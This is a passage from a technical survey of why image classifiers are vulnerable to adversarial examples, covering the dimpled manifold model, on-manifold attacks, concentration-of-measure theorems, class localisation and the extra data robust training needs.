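Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that a trained boundary runs almost parallel to the manifold. They illustrate this with a cube in which the manifold is a flat sheet halfway up, with clusters of cats and clusters of guacamole scattered across it. In their model, the boundary is nearly horizontal, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the guacamole, rather than the vertical wall winding between the clusters that one might expect. The network therefore labels a large region of inputs below every cat as guacamole, though none of them looks like guacamole.

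Training would produce this shape in two phases. At first the boundary has a random position, perhaps well above or below the sheet. Images of one class are then on the wrong side, so training pushes the boundary towards them, and it soon settles close to the sheet. In the second, slower phase, training bends the boundary slightly around each cluster. The network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the sheet, so these shallow bends (the dimples) are enough to give confident answers.

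A revised version of the paper by Shamir and colleagues shows both phases in small networks trained on a line in the plane and on a sheet in three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly over the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. This matches the prediction, but we can't tell from distance alone whether the boundary is parallel to the manifold.

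Shamir and colleagues use the model to explain why perturbations look like noise. If the direction from a cat to the nearest guacamole is (1, 0, 0, …, 0), a random perpendicular direction of length 1 has a zero followed by n − 1 numbers of size about 1/√n. A CIFAR-10 perturbation of length 0.3 in such a direction changes each pixel value by about 1.4 brightness steps, up or down. But the perpendicular directions also include smooth patterns, so this doesn't fully explain why the network responds to the noisy ones. In the revised paper, they also note that ℓ∞ attacks change every pixel by the same amount, which makes any perturbation look more like static. Perturbations from ℓ2 attacks often form a halo around the object.

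On this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. The boundary moves away from the images in the perpendicular direction while its distance along the manifold hardly changes, so the gradient turns partly towards the manifold. This would explain why perturbations for robust networks look more like the target class. But deeper dimples should require sharper bends, whereas Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary near images. The account and this finding could be compatible if the measured points lie at the flat bottoms of wide dimples, but nobody has shown that they do.

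### Perturbations on and off the manifold

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders that compress an image to k numbers before reconstructing it. Slightly changing each number in turn and reconstructing the image gives k directions, which they treated as the tangent space. They then ran projected gradient descent (PGD) in three ways: with no restriction, with every step confined to these directions, and with every step perpendicular to them.

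The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations they found. The fifth column gives the length expected for a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, using the r√(n/k) rule for nearly flat boundaries.

| Dataset | k | No restriction | Along the manifold | Expected in a random subspace | Off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 7.1 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 0.305 |
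| ImageNet | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.849 | 0.97 | 0.152 |

The perturbations along the manifold were four to six times as long as the unrestricted ones. One perturbation along the manifold turned a 7 into a 9 by closing a loop at the top, and another recoloured a plane and shortened its wings to make it more like a bird. The perturbations off the manifold looked like faint noise around the object. On ImageNet, even the longer perturbations were spread over too many pixels to make a visible difference.

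Shamir and colleagues take the difference in length as strong support for their model. But confining an attack to any small subspace makes it harder. On the colour datasets, attacking along the manifold was about as hard as attacking within a random subspace would be, and on MNIST it was easier. The results off the manifold are equally uninformative, because removing 128 of 3,072 directions at random would lengthen the shortest perturbation by only about 2%.

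Chance also explains most of what Shamir and colleagues found when they measured how much of an unrestricted perturbation lay along the manifold. The whole perturbation was 3.7 times as long as its part along the manifold on MNIST, 5.6 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 times on ImageNet. For random noise the ratios would be 7, 4.9 and 6.5, so only the CIFAR-10 perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than noise. The part along the manifold produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the scores. For a linear score and a random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional input space, the share would be k/n, or about 2%, 4% and 2%.

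Their best evidence comes from artificial data, where they knew the manifold exactly. They mapped 128 numbers to 3,072 in three ways and labelled each input by whether the average of its 128 numbers was above one half. With the two curved mappings, the first PGD step was 33 and 18 times as long as its component along the manifold, compared with 4.9 for noise. With the linear mapping the ratio was 1.0, so the step lay entirely within the manifold. High codimension therefore isn't enough to push perturbations off the manifold, at least when the data are flat and a flat boundary separates them. It is unclear how closely natural images resemble these artificial surfaces.

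In a video review listed as Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, the presenter rejects the dimpled manifold model and proposes a "Stretchy Feature Model" instead. Shamir and colleagues name transfer as the main open problem. They hope the manifold's common shape will explain it, but two boundaries close to the same manifold could still have dimples in different places.

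### Adversarial examples on the manifold

According to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018), it was widely accepted that adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but there was little experimental support for this idea. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes it as one of several competing explanations in its survey of earlier work.

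To test the idea on a known manifold, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest image that the same letter and font could produce. It was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Random noise would again leave at nearly the same angle, because the transformations have only six dimensions out of 784, so about 9% of a random perturbation's length would lie along the manifold.

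They then looked for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. The attack changes the numbers a generator uses to produce the image, such as the angle of a letter, rather than editing the pixels directly. For real datasets they trained a separate generator for each class, so that a changed 8 should still be an 8. They also required the true class to remain the most probable one, since otherwise the network's new answer might be right.

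Adversarial examples do exist on the data manifold, but they were significantly harder to find. The perturbations changed the images in meaningful ways, such as by removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, and usually altered the pixels more than ordinary adversarial perturbations did. An adversarial example therefore doesn't have to leave the manifold. Leaving it isn't sufficient either, because random noise does so and rarely changes the network's answer.

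Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error fell and attacks on the manifold succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They concluded that adversarial examples on the manifold are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on inputs that could have appeared in the test set. Test error and the success rate of attacks on the manifold were clearly related for the letters and for handwritten characters, and less so for clothing, where the generators were less accurate.

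This supports the manifold account more strongly than the angles do. If training constrains the boundary only where the data lie, more data should correct mistakes on the manifold but do little to correct those beside it. Adversarial training also tries to correct the mistakes beside the manifold, and on the artificial letters it needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the accuracy of ordinary training.

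### Locating the manifold of natural images

Nobody knows where the manifold of photographs is. Shamir and colleagues report that their autoencoders' reconstructions were on average 2.1 away from the originals on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet. That distance is 26 times the length of the average adversarial perturbation on CIFAR-10 and 260 times on ImageNet. The mean squared errors reported with these distances imply much smaller ones, about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, but even these exceed the perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An autoencoder this inaccurate may still give roughly the right tangent directions, but it can't be used to determine whether a photograph with a perturbation of length 0.3 is on the manifold or beside it.

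Even the manifold's number of dimensions is uncertain. The blog Mind the Manifold, reviewing the work of Salvatore and colleagues, gives about 20 dimensions for the natural images of any one class. Shamir and colleagues used 128 for two CIFAR-10 classes and 3,584 for two ImageNet classes, and acknowledge that these may be too many. Reconstructing fine detail can take more numbers than describing the main ways in which images vary. The choice matters because a direction that counts as along the manifold with 3,584 dimensions may count as off it with 20.

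Stutz and colleagues had similar trouble with faces. Their generators produced mostly unrealistic adversarial examples, so many of the supposedly on-manifold images were probably off the manifold.

Tanay and Griffin's account requires only that the data vary little in some directions, and researchers can find such directions without locating a manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) looked for them in a version of CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a shared space. The representations of adversarial images had more of their length in the directions in which those of clean images varied least. This fits boundary tilting, but it is a result about the network's internal representations. A perturbation can push a representation in an unusual direction even if the change to the pixels is no more perpendicular to the image manifold than noise is.

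## From 2018: are adversarial examples unavoidable in high dimensions?

The explanations so far attribute adversarial examples to networks or the way people train them. In 2018, several groups tried to prove that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples in a space with enough dimensions, because almost every point in such a space lies close to any region of reasonable size. The theorems are correct, but they rely on assumptions that photographs do not meet.

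### Concentration of measure on a sphere

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n in size, so the point typically lies about that far above or below the equator. This distance is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.045 in 500. Almost the whole surface of a sphere in 500 dimensions therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever point is chosen as the north pole.

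If we enlarge the southern half of the sphere to include every point within 0.1 of it, the resulting region covers 55% of the surface in three dimensions and almost 99% in 500 dimensions.

The isoperimetric inequality extends this to sets of any shape, a result called concentration of measure on the sphere. In the plane, the inequality means that a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with the same area. On the sphere, the corresponding shape is a cap, the part of the surface above some height. Of all sets with the same area, a cap grows least when we add every point within a distance ε of it. A half sphere is a cap, so any other set covering half the surface, however scattered, grows at least as much.

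Small sets are also close to most points. A cap covering 1% of the surface of the 500-dimensional sphere contains the points above a height of 0.104, so the average point is about 0.1 away from it. If a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong, the average point is at most about 0.1 from an error, wherever the errors are.

### The concentric-spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The main network had two hidden layers and was trained on 50 million different points. The team tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors.

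The team did find errors by running PGD for up to 1,000 steps and rescaling the point to its original length after each one, which kept it on its own sphere and its true class unchanged. The nearest errors found were on average 0.18 away from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors lie exactly on the data manifold, so moving off the manifold cannot explain them.

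The attack found no errors for networks trained in 10 to 90 dimensions, although some may exist. In 100 dimensions, however, the average distance to the nearest error levelled off at about 0.7.

Gilmer and colleagues used the isoperimetric inequality to link the two measurements. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to its error set (the set of all inputs it gets wrong) is at most about

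Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a standard bell curve into a number of standard deviations. At n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to 0.10. Doubling the distance requires cutting the error rate to about 2 in a million. Finding no errors in 10 million samples is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 in 10 million, which would allow an average distance of 0.22. The network's 0.18 is therefore not far below the best possible for a classifier with that error rate.

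The team also trained 60 networks of three designs, on between 1,000 points and an unlimited supply, and measured the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error during training. While the error rate was still high enough to measure, the average distance was always close to the theoretical maximum for that rate, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. On this task, the networks' errors could therefore be moved much further from the data only by reducing the error rate.

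One of the three designs was simple enough to show how a network can be so accurate and still have errors. After a rotation of the input, its boundary is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

and it makes no errors if every coefficient αᵢ is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Trained on 50 million points, it learned 500 correct coefficients. Trained on one million, it got most of them wrong (the paper gives both 325 and 394), but its estimated error rate was still no higher than 1 in 100 billion. For a random point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient and the mistakes cancel out. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards the axes whose coefficients are too large. Even when the team started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps, while the average loss kept improving.

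Gilmer and colleagues found that a similar limit for MNIST would have to be much looser. Digits vary far more in some directions than in others. They drew a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variation so that 1% of the digits lay beyond it. The average distance from a digit to that region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. No theorem based on the error rate alone can therefore explain why this network's errors are so close to the digits.

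### A theorem that needs no errors

The spheres theorem does not cover perfect classifiers. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a result that also covers them, by measuring the distance to other classes instead of to errors.

Suppose the data lie on a sphere of radius 1 and a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to some class, say "cat". With several classes, at most one can have more than half. Everything the classifier labels as something else then covers at least half the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, all but a share

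√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere lies within ε of that region. A cat is safe only if the classifier labels it correctly and no point within ε has another label, so every safe cat must be in the small remaining share. If cats are nowhere more than V times as dense as a uniform spread over the sphere, the probability that a random cat is safe is at most V times that share. With n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and V = 1, it is about 1 in 7 million.

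Images live in a cube, where the most resistant shape is not known in general. Shafahi and colleagues used an inequality that doesn't require knowing it. If a region fills a share Φ(a) of the cube, the points within an ℓ2 distance ε of it fill at least Φ(a + √(2π)·ε). For a region that fills half the cube, a = 0, so at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube is out of reach. A standard bound on the tail of the bell curve is

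1 − Φ(z) ≤ exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)).

Putting z = √(2π)·ε gives exp(−πε²)/(2πε). If the density of a class never exceeds U, where 1 is the density of uniform static, a random member of that class is misclassified or within ε of another label with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

In the paper's simplified formulas, the exponent is −2πε², which does not follow from the inequality. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects this as a typo.

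With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is over 99%. A distance of 1 is short, since two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are typically 22.6 apart. But U = 1 describes a class whose images are uniform random noise. If ten classes don't overlap, at least one of them fills no more than a tenth of the cube, so its U is at least 10. With U = 10 and the same ε, the theorem gives a probability of 93%.

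The cube bound does not depend on n, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a classifier separates bright pictures from dark ones at an average pixel value of 0.5. The distance of a random point from this boundary has a standard deviation of 0.29 in any number of dimensions, so more than 99.9% of points are within 1 of it. The cube gets larger as n grows, so the same distance becomes smaller relative to the cube.

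The theorem is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. If a classifier looks at one pixel and separates values below 0.5 from those above, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 enlarges either half of the cube by only 3% of the whole. Shafahi and colleagues point out that such classifiers nearly match their bound, so a better proof could not improve the bound much. They also proved a version for attacks that change only a few pixels. For a class with U = 1, changing 150 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10-sized image is enough for a successful attack more than 99% of the time.

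### What counts as an adversarial example

Suppose a perturbation turns a handwritten 7 into a real 9, and the classifier labels it "9". Shafahi and colleagues count this as an adversarial example because the label differs from the true class of the original image. When classes fill the cube, many of the examples their theorem guarantees may be of this kind, and a person would also label the perturbed images differently from the originals.

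Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, don't use true labels at all. They count any change in the classifier's answer. They assume that a generator produces the images from d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, and that it stretches distances by at most a factor L. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images whose label can change within a distance η is at least

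1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If the images are scaled to a typical length of about √d, 2L is comparatively short whenever d is large and the generator is smooth.

The same argument gives a theorem about transfer. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of images, then for at least the share above minus 2δ, each image has a single perturbation of length η that changes both classifiers' answers. On this account, adversarial examples could transfer simply because accurate classifiers mostly agree.

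The perturbations the theorem guarantees are, however, much longer than the ones that fool real networks. Using a trained generator with d = 100, Fawzi and colleagues estimated that perturbations 10% as long as a typical CIFAR-10 image are enough to fool any classifier on at least a quarter of the images. Perturbations 0.02% as long as a typical image were enough to fool ordinary networks on a quarter of the images, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained network. The theorem therefore does not rule out networks 50 to 500 times as robust as these.

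Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, count an altered image as an adversarial example only if the classifier labels it wrongly, so the 7 that became a 9 doesn't count. A perfect classifier then has no adversarial examples, but almost any other classifier does if the space is concentrated. Let α(b) be the largest share of the space that can be further than b from a set holding at least half of it. Suppose a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b). If at least half of the space were further than b from every error, all but a share α(b) of the space would be within b of that half. The errors would not all fit in the remainder, so at least one would be within b of that half, which is a contradiction. More than half of the space is therefore within b of an error, and extending this region by another b reaches nearly everything.

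Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that this applies to spheres, cubes, bell-curve distributions and any input made of n independent parts. In the last case, changing on the order of √n parts is enough.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | What counts as an adversarial example | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | A nearby error | No |
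| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | A nearby error | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Limited density on a sphere or cube | A nearby point whose label differs from the original's true class | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with random inputs | A nearby point with a different label | Yes |

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, studies when a classifier must make errors under attack even if it makes none on unaltered images. If an attacker can replace images of two different classes with the same altered image, no classifier can label both correctly. The lowest possible error rate under attack therefore depends on how many images in one class can be paired with nearby images in another. For real data, this depends on how much space the classes fill and how far apart they are.

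### Real classes are not spread out

The cube theorem loses its force very quickly as a class becomes more compact. Suppose a class fills a share s of the range in each dimension, and so a share sⁿ of the cube's volume. Its density U is then at least 1/sⁿ. The bound gives a probability above zero only if

n · ln(1/s) < πε² + ln(2πε).

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, the right side is about 318, so s must be above 0.90. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a class that fills less than about 90% of the range in each dimension, even though a perturbation of length 10 is clearly visible, with a root-mean-square change of 46 brightness steps per pixel value. At ε = 1, s must be above 0.998.

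Photographs are much less spread out than this, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged the problem and illustrated it with enlarged MNIST digits, as Tanay and Griffin had done for linear classifiers. They proved that the best ℓ2 robustness any classifier can achieve grows in proportion to the image's ℓ2 length. The extra dimensions make no difference because the class becomes more concentrated at the same rate. Adversarially trained networks followed this prediction, but ordinary ones did not.

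Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (n = 3,136) with CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions.

### Measuring concentration in image datasets

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tried to measure how close errors have to be in real datasets. The researchers looked for a region that contains a given share of the images but includes as few others as possible when expanded by the attacker's budget. For ℓ∞ attacks, they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, drew a high-dimensional box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They chose the region using training images and measured it on test images.

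One such region contained 5.94% of the CIFAR-10 test images and expanded to include only 18.13% at a budget of 8/255. To compare it with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, they looked for a region with a similar error rate on unaltered images.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Source of errors | Errors on unaltered images | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
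| MNIST, 0.3 | Constructed region | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constructed region | 14.22% | 29.21% |

The gap between the network and the constructed region was small on MNIST but large on CIFAR-10. Concentration of measure can't explain the CIFAR-10 gap, because the constructed region is subject to the same geometry. The best network on RobustBench now gets 26.29% of CIFAR-10 images wrong at this budget, so better networks have closed some of the 2019 gap.

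Each of these regions is the set of inputs that a hypothetical classifier gets wrong while being right everywhere else. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that learning such a classifier may be very difficult or even impossible. The measurement disproves the claim that concentration alone forces errors to be as close as they are in trained networks, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a network to match the hypothetical classifiers.

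### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They proved that, for data inside a ball of radius 1, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its members in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε). They call such a class "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer word "localised".

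The proof starts from the region of images that the classifier assigns to a given class. An image in this region is safe only if it is at least ε from the boundary, and trimming a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume. For example, trimming 0.01 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99³⁰⁷² of its volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. If the classifier is robust, almost all of the class must lie in the volume that remains.

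Localisation isn't sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the classes are also well separated, which means roughly that few members of any class lie within 2ε of the regions where the other classes are localised. The classifier gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's region.

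They illustrate this on the sphere. The members of one class are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 0.1 from the north pole. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is infinite at the pole, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply to it, and a flat cut at a distance of 0.1 from the pole separates the classes. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can move only a tenth of the first class across the cut. In high dimensions, hardly any of the second class is within reach either, because nearly all of it is close to the equator.

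The two sets of theorems are consistent. Robust classification is impossible if the classes are spread out and possible if they are compact and far apart. Pal and colleagues infer from human vision that natural images are localised, but their general theorem doesn't provide a way to train a robust network.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localisation and vulnerability as the number of dimensions grew. They shrank large pictures to several sizes, so that each size showed the same subjects. The tasks were to identify 15 kinds of vegetable seed, to identify 30 kinds of food, and to determine which of 10 AI image generators had made a picture.

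To measure localisation, they fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its pictures varied. The average width of the box (the geometric mean over all dimensions) was 28% to 45% of the pixel range at 32 pixels a side, depending on the task, and 5% to 10% at 96 pixels. At 32 pixels, n is again 3,072, so even the largest average is well short of the 90% that the cube theorem requires at ε = 10. For a class with a width of 45%, the theorem gives no information until ε reaches about 28, more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

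Adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution increased, although robustness could have improved if localisation were all that mattered. The team trained 192 networks, using four architectures and four resolutions, with ordinary training or one of three defences. They measured how large a perturbation had to be to fool each network on 90% of the images it normally got right. The table shows the most robust network for each task at the lowest and highest resolutions, with the paper's mean squared errors converted to brightness steps and ℓ2 lengths.

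| Task | Typical change per pixel value, 64 px | Typical change per pixel value, 400 px | ℓ2 length, 64 px | ℓ2 length, 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per pixel fell in every case but its ℓ2 length rose, so whether the larger pictures are more vulnerable depends on the measure. The change per pixel is the fairer measure, since a larger picture is a longer vector. If robustness had kept pace with the size of the picture, as it can for enlarged digits, the ℓ2 lengths would have risen by a factor of 6.25, but they rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.7. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the image-generator task, even the ℓ2 length fell, from 0.29 to 0.16.

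Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, which force a particular wrong label. They showed that these attacks require only a fixed extra distance if each label fills at least a fixed share of the cube. For a share of one tenth, the extra distance is about 0.86 in any number of dimensions. In the experiments on food, the mean squared error of a targeted attack was 3.6 times that of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. On the image-generator task, the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9.

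These results are evidence that the inevitability theorems don't explain adversarial examples in photographs. As resolution increased, the classes moved further from the theorems' assumptions, so the guarantees became weaker while the networks became more vulnerable. The link between dimension and vulnerability comes from experiments, so it doesn't depend on the theorems. It agrees with the earlier finding that gradients grow with image size in ordinary networks.

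The cause of the link is less certain. Larger versions of a photograph contain fine detail that smaller ones lack, and networks may rely on it. This seems especially likely for the image generators, which may differ only in faint traces. Three of the four architectures had already been trained on ImageNet when the team retrained them. The fourth, based on CLIP, resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so it received no more detail at 400 pixels than at 224.

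Adversarial training may have favoured the small pictures. The team used 200 steps with a step size of 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is standard, the training perturbations could never be longer than 2. That allows a change of up to 4.6 brightness steps per pixel value at 64 pixels, but only 0.7 at 400. This limit can't explain the trend in networks with ordinary training.

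Some of the apparent increase in localisation may be an artefact of having too few pictures. Fitting a box with any volume requires more pictures than dimensions, so the team made 36 to 100 altered copies of each original by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering it. At 96 pixels there are 27,648 dimensions, and some classes still had only about 30,000 pictures, nearly all of them altered. With so few pictures per dimension, the box can come out too narrow in many directions. The comparison at 32 pixels is more reliable because it has about ten pictures per dimension, and the classes there were already too compact for the cube theorem to apply.

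Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks. They did not measure how far apart the classes are. By a theorem of Pal and colleagues, that distance determines whether localised classes allow a robust classifier.

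## From 2018: why training settles on fragile boundaries

Ordinary training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists for the dataset. The training set may be too small to learn it from, or gradient descent may tend toward a fragile classifier even with plenty of data. The network may also have too few parameters to fit its training data smoothly.

### The extra data that robustness needs

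*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared how many training examples a classifier needs for ordinary accuracy and for robust accuracy. In its main example, the average pictures of the two classes are μ and −μ, where μ is a vector of length √n. Each picture is its class average plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel.

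One training picture is enough to classify nearly all new ones correctly if σ is at most a small multiple of n^(1/4). For example, if n = 3,072, every entry of μ is 1 or −1, and σ = 4, then the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel is four times the size of the signal. If the weight vector w is a training picture from the first class, the score w·x of a new picture from that class averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 940, and the classifier mislabels about 1 picture in 2,000.

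An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower this score by ε‖w‖₁. Because w includes the noise of the training picture, its entries average about 3.3 in size instead of 1. A budget of 0.3 therefore lowers the score by about 3,000, which is enough to fool the classifier on about half of all pictures. If the weights were μ, the same budget would lower the score by only 922, and the classifier's answer would almost never change.

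Averaging N training pictures divides the noise in w by √N. As long as the noise still dominates, the budget that cancels the average score is about

ε ≈ √N / (0.8σ).

The number of pictures needed is therefore proportional to ε²σ², or to ε²√n when σ is as large as the single-picture result allows. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√n/log n pictures, any classifier has an expected error of nearly one half under attack. Since √n is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, the same ε would require about seven times as many pictures at ImageNet's size.

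In a second example, every pixel is either black or white, and noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many more pictures to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each pixel back to black or white does not. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network gave close to the best robustness known at the time for a budget of 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found the gap that their theory predicts. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified all of its training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. It still classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. The extra images may not need labels. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) cites a result that, with unlabelled data, high robust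 accuracy requires no more labelled examples than ordinary accuracy.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

With unlimited data, the classifier that uses μ as its weights is the best possible with or without an attacker. A small change to the example makes accuracy and robustness conflict, however much data is available. Suppose that 100 pixel values have class averages of ±1, the other 2,972 have averages of only ±0.2, and σ = 5. The most accurate classifier weights every pixel value by its class average and is right 99.8% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 4% under an attack with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to reverse the evidence from the weak values. A classifier that ignores the weak values is right 97.7% of the time without an attack and 84% of the time under the same attack.

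The conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears if every picture is more than 2ε from every picture of another class, because some classifier is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. That classifier may not be learnable, however, and in practice robust networks are nearly always less accurate. Bunzel compared the networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

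| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Average accuracy on unaltered images | Average robust accuracy | Average accuracy lost | Average loss, exact design matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
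| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

Of the 184 robust networks compared with ordinary networks of the same design, only two were more accurate, both by less than half a point. However, the loss of accuracy seems to shrink as robust training improves. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks for the 8/255 budget average 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images, six points above the average for the whole group. If accuracy and robustness were strictly opposed, the most robust networks should be the least accurate. The large loss on CIFAR-100 is also consistent with a shortage of data, since that dataset has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10.

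In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) try to ease the trade-off by training one layer at a time, so that each layer keeps images of the same class close together and different classes apart. Their main tests use random noise and the single-step fast gradient sign method, on MNIST and a shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10. These tests are weak evidence of robustness, because many defences that withstand a single-step attack fail against stronger ones.

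### The implicit bias of gradient descent

A network with more parameters than training images can usually fit the images in many ways. Gradient descent favours some of these solutions over others, even though nothing in the loss requires it. This tendency is called the implicit bias of gradient descent.

For one family of networks, mathematicians know roughly what gradient descent prefers. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so they grow forever, and only their relative sizes settle down. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that these settle towards a solution of

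minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image,

where θ stands for all the parameters, f is the network's output and yᵢ is the correct label, +1 or −1. In other words, training looks for the smallest parameters that classify every training image by a fixed margin. (Strictly, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum and may not be one.) The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and a network that already classifies all its training images correctly. Multiplying all the parameters by a constant must also multiply the output by a fixed power of that constant.

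For a linear classifier, this preference for small weights is ideal, at least in the ℓ2 norm. An image's distance to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, so the smallest weights put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training image. With a hidden layer, small parameters no longer guarantee a distant boundary.

### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

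In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) show this with n training inputs, half in each class. Each input has a single non-zero coordinate, equal to √n. In one network, each input has its own hidden unit, which outputs 1 for that input while all the other units are well below the point where they switch on. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation longer than √n/2, or about 28 for n = 3,072.

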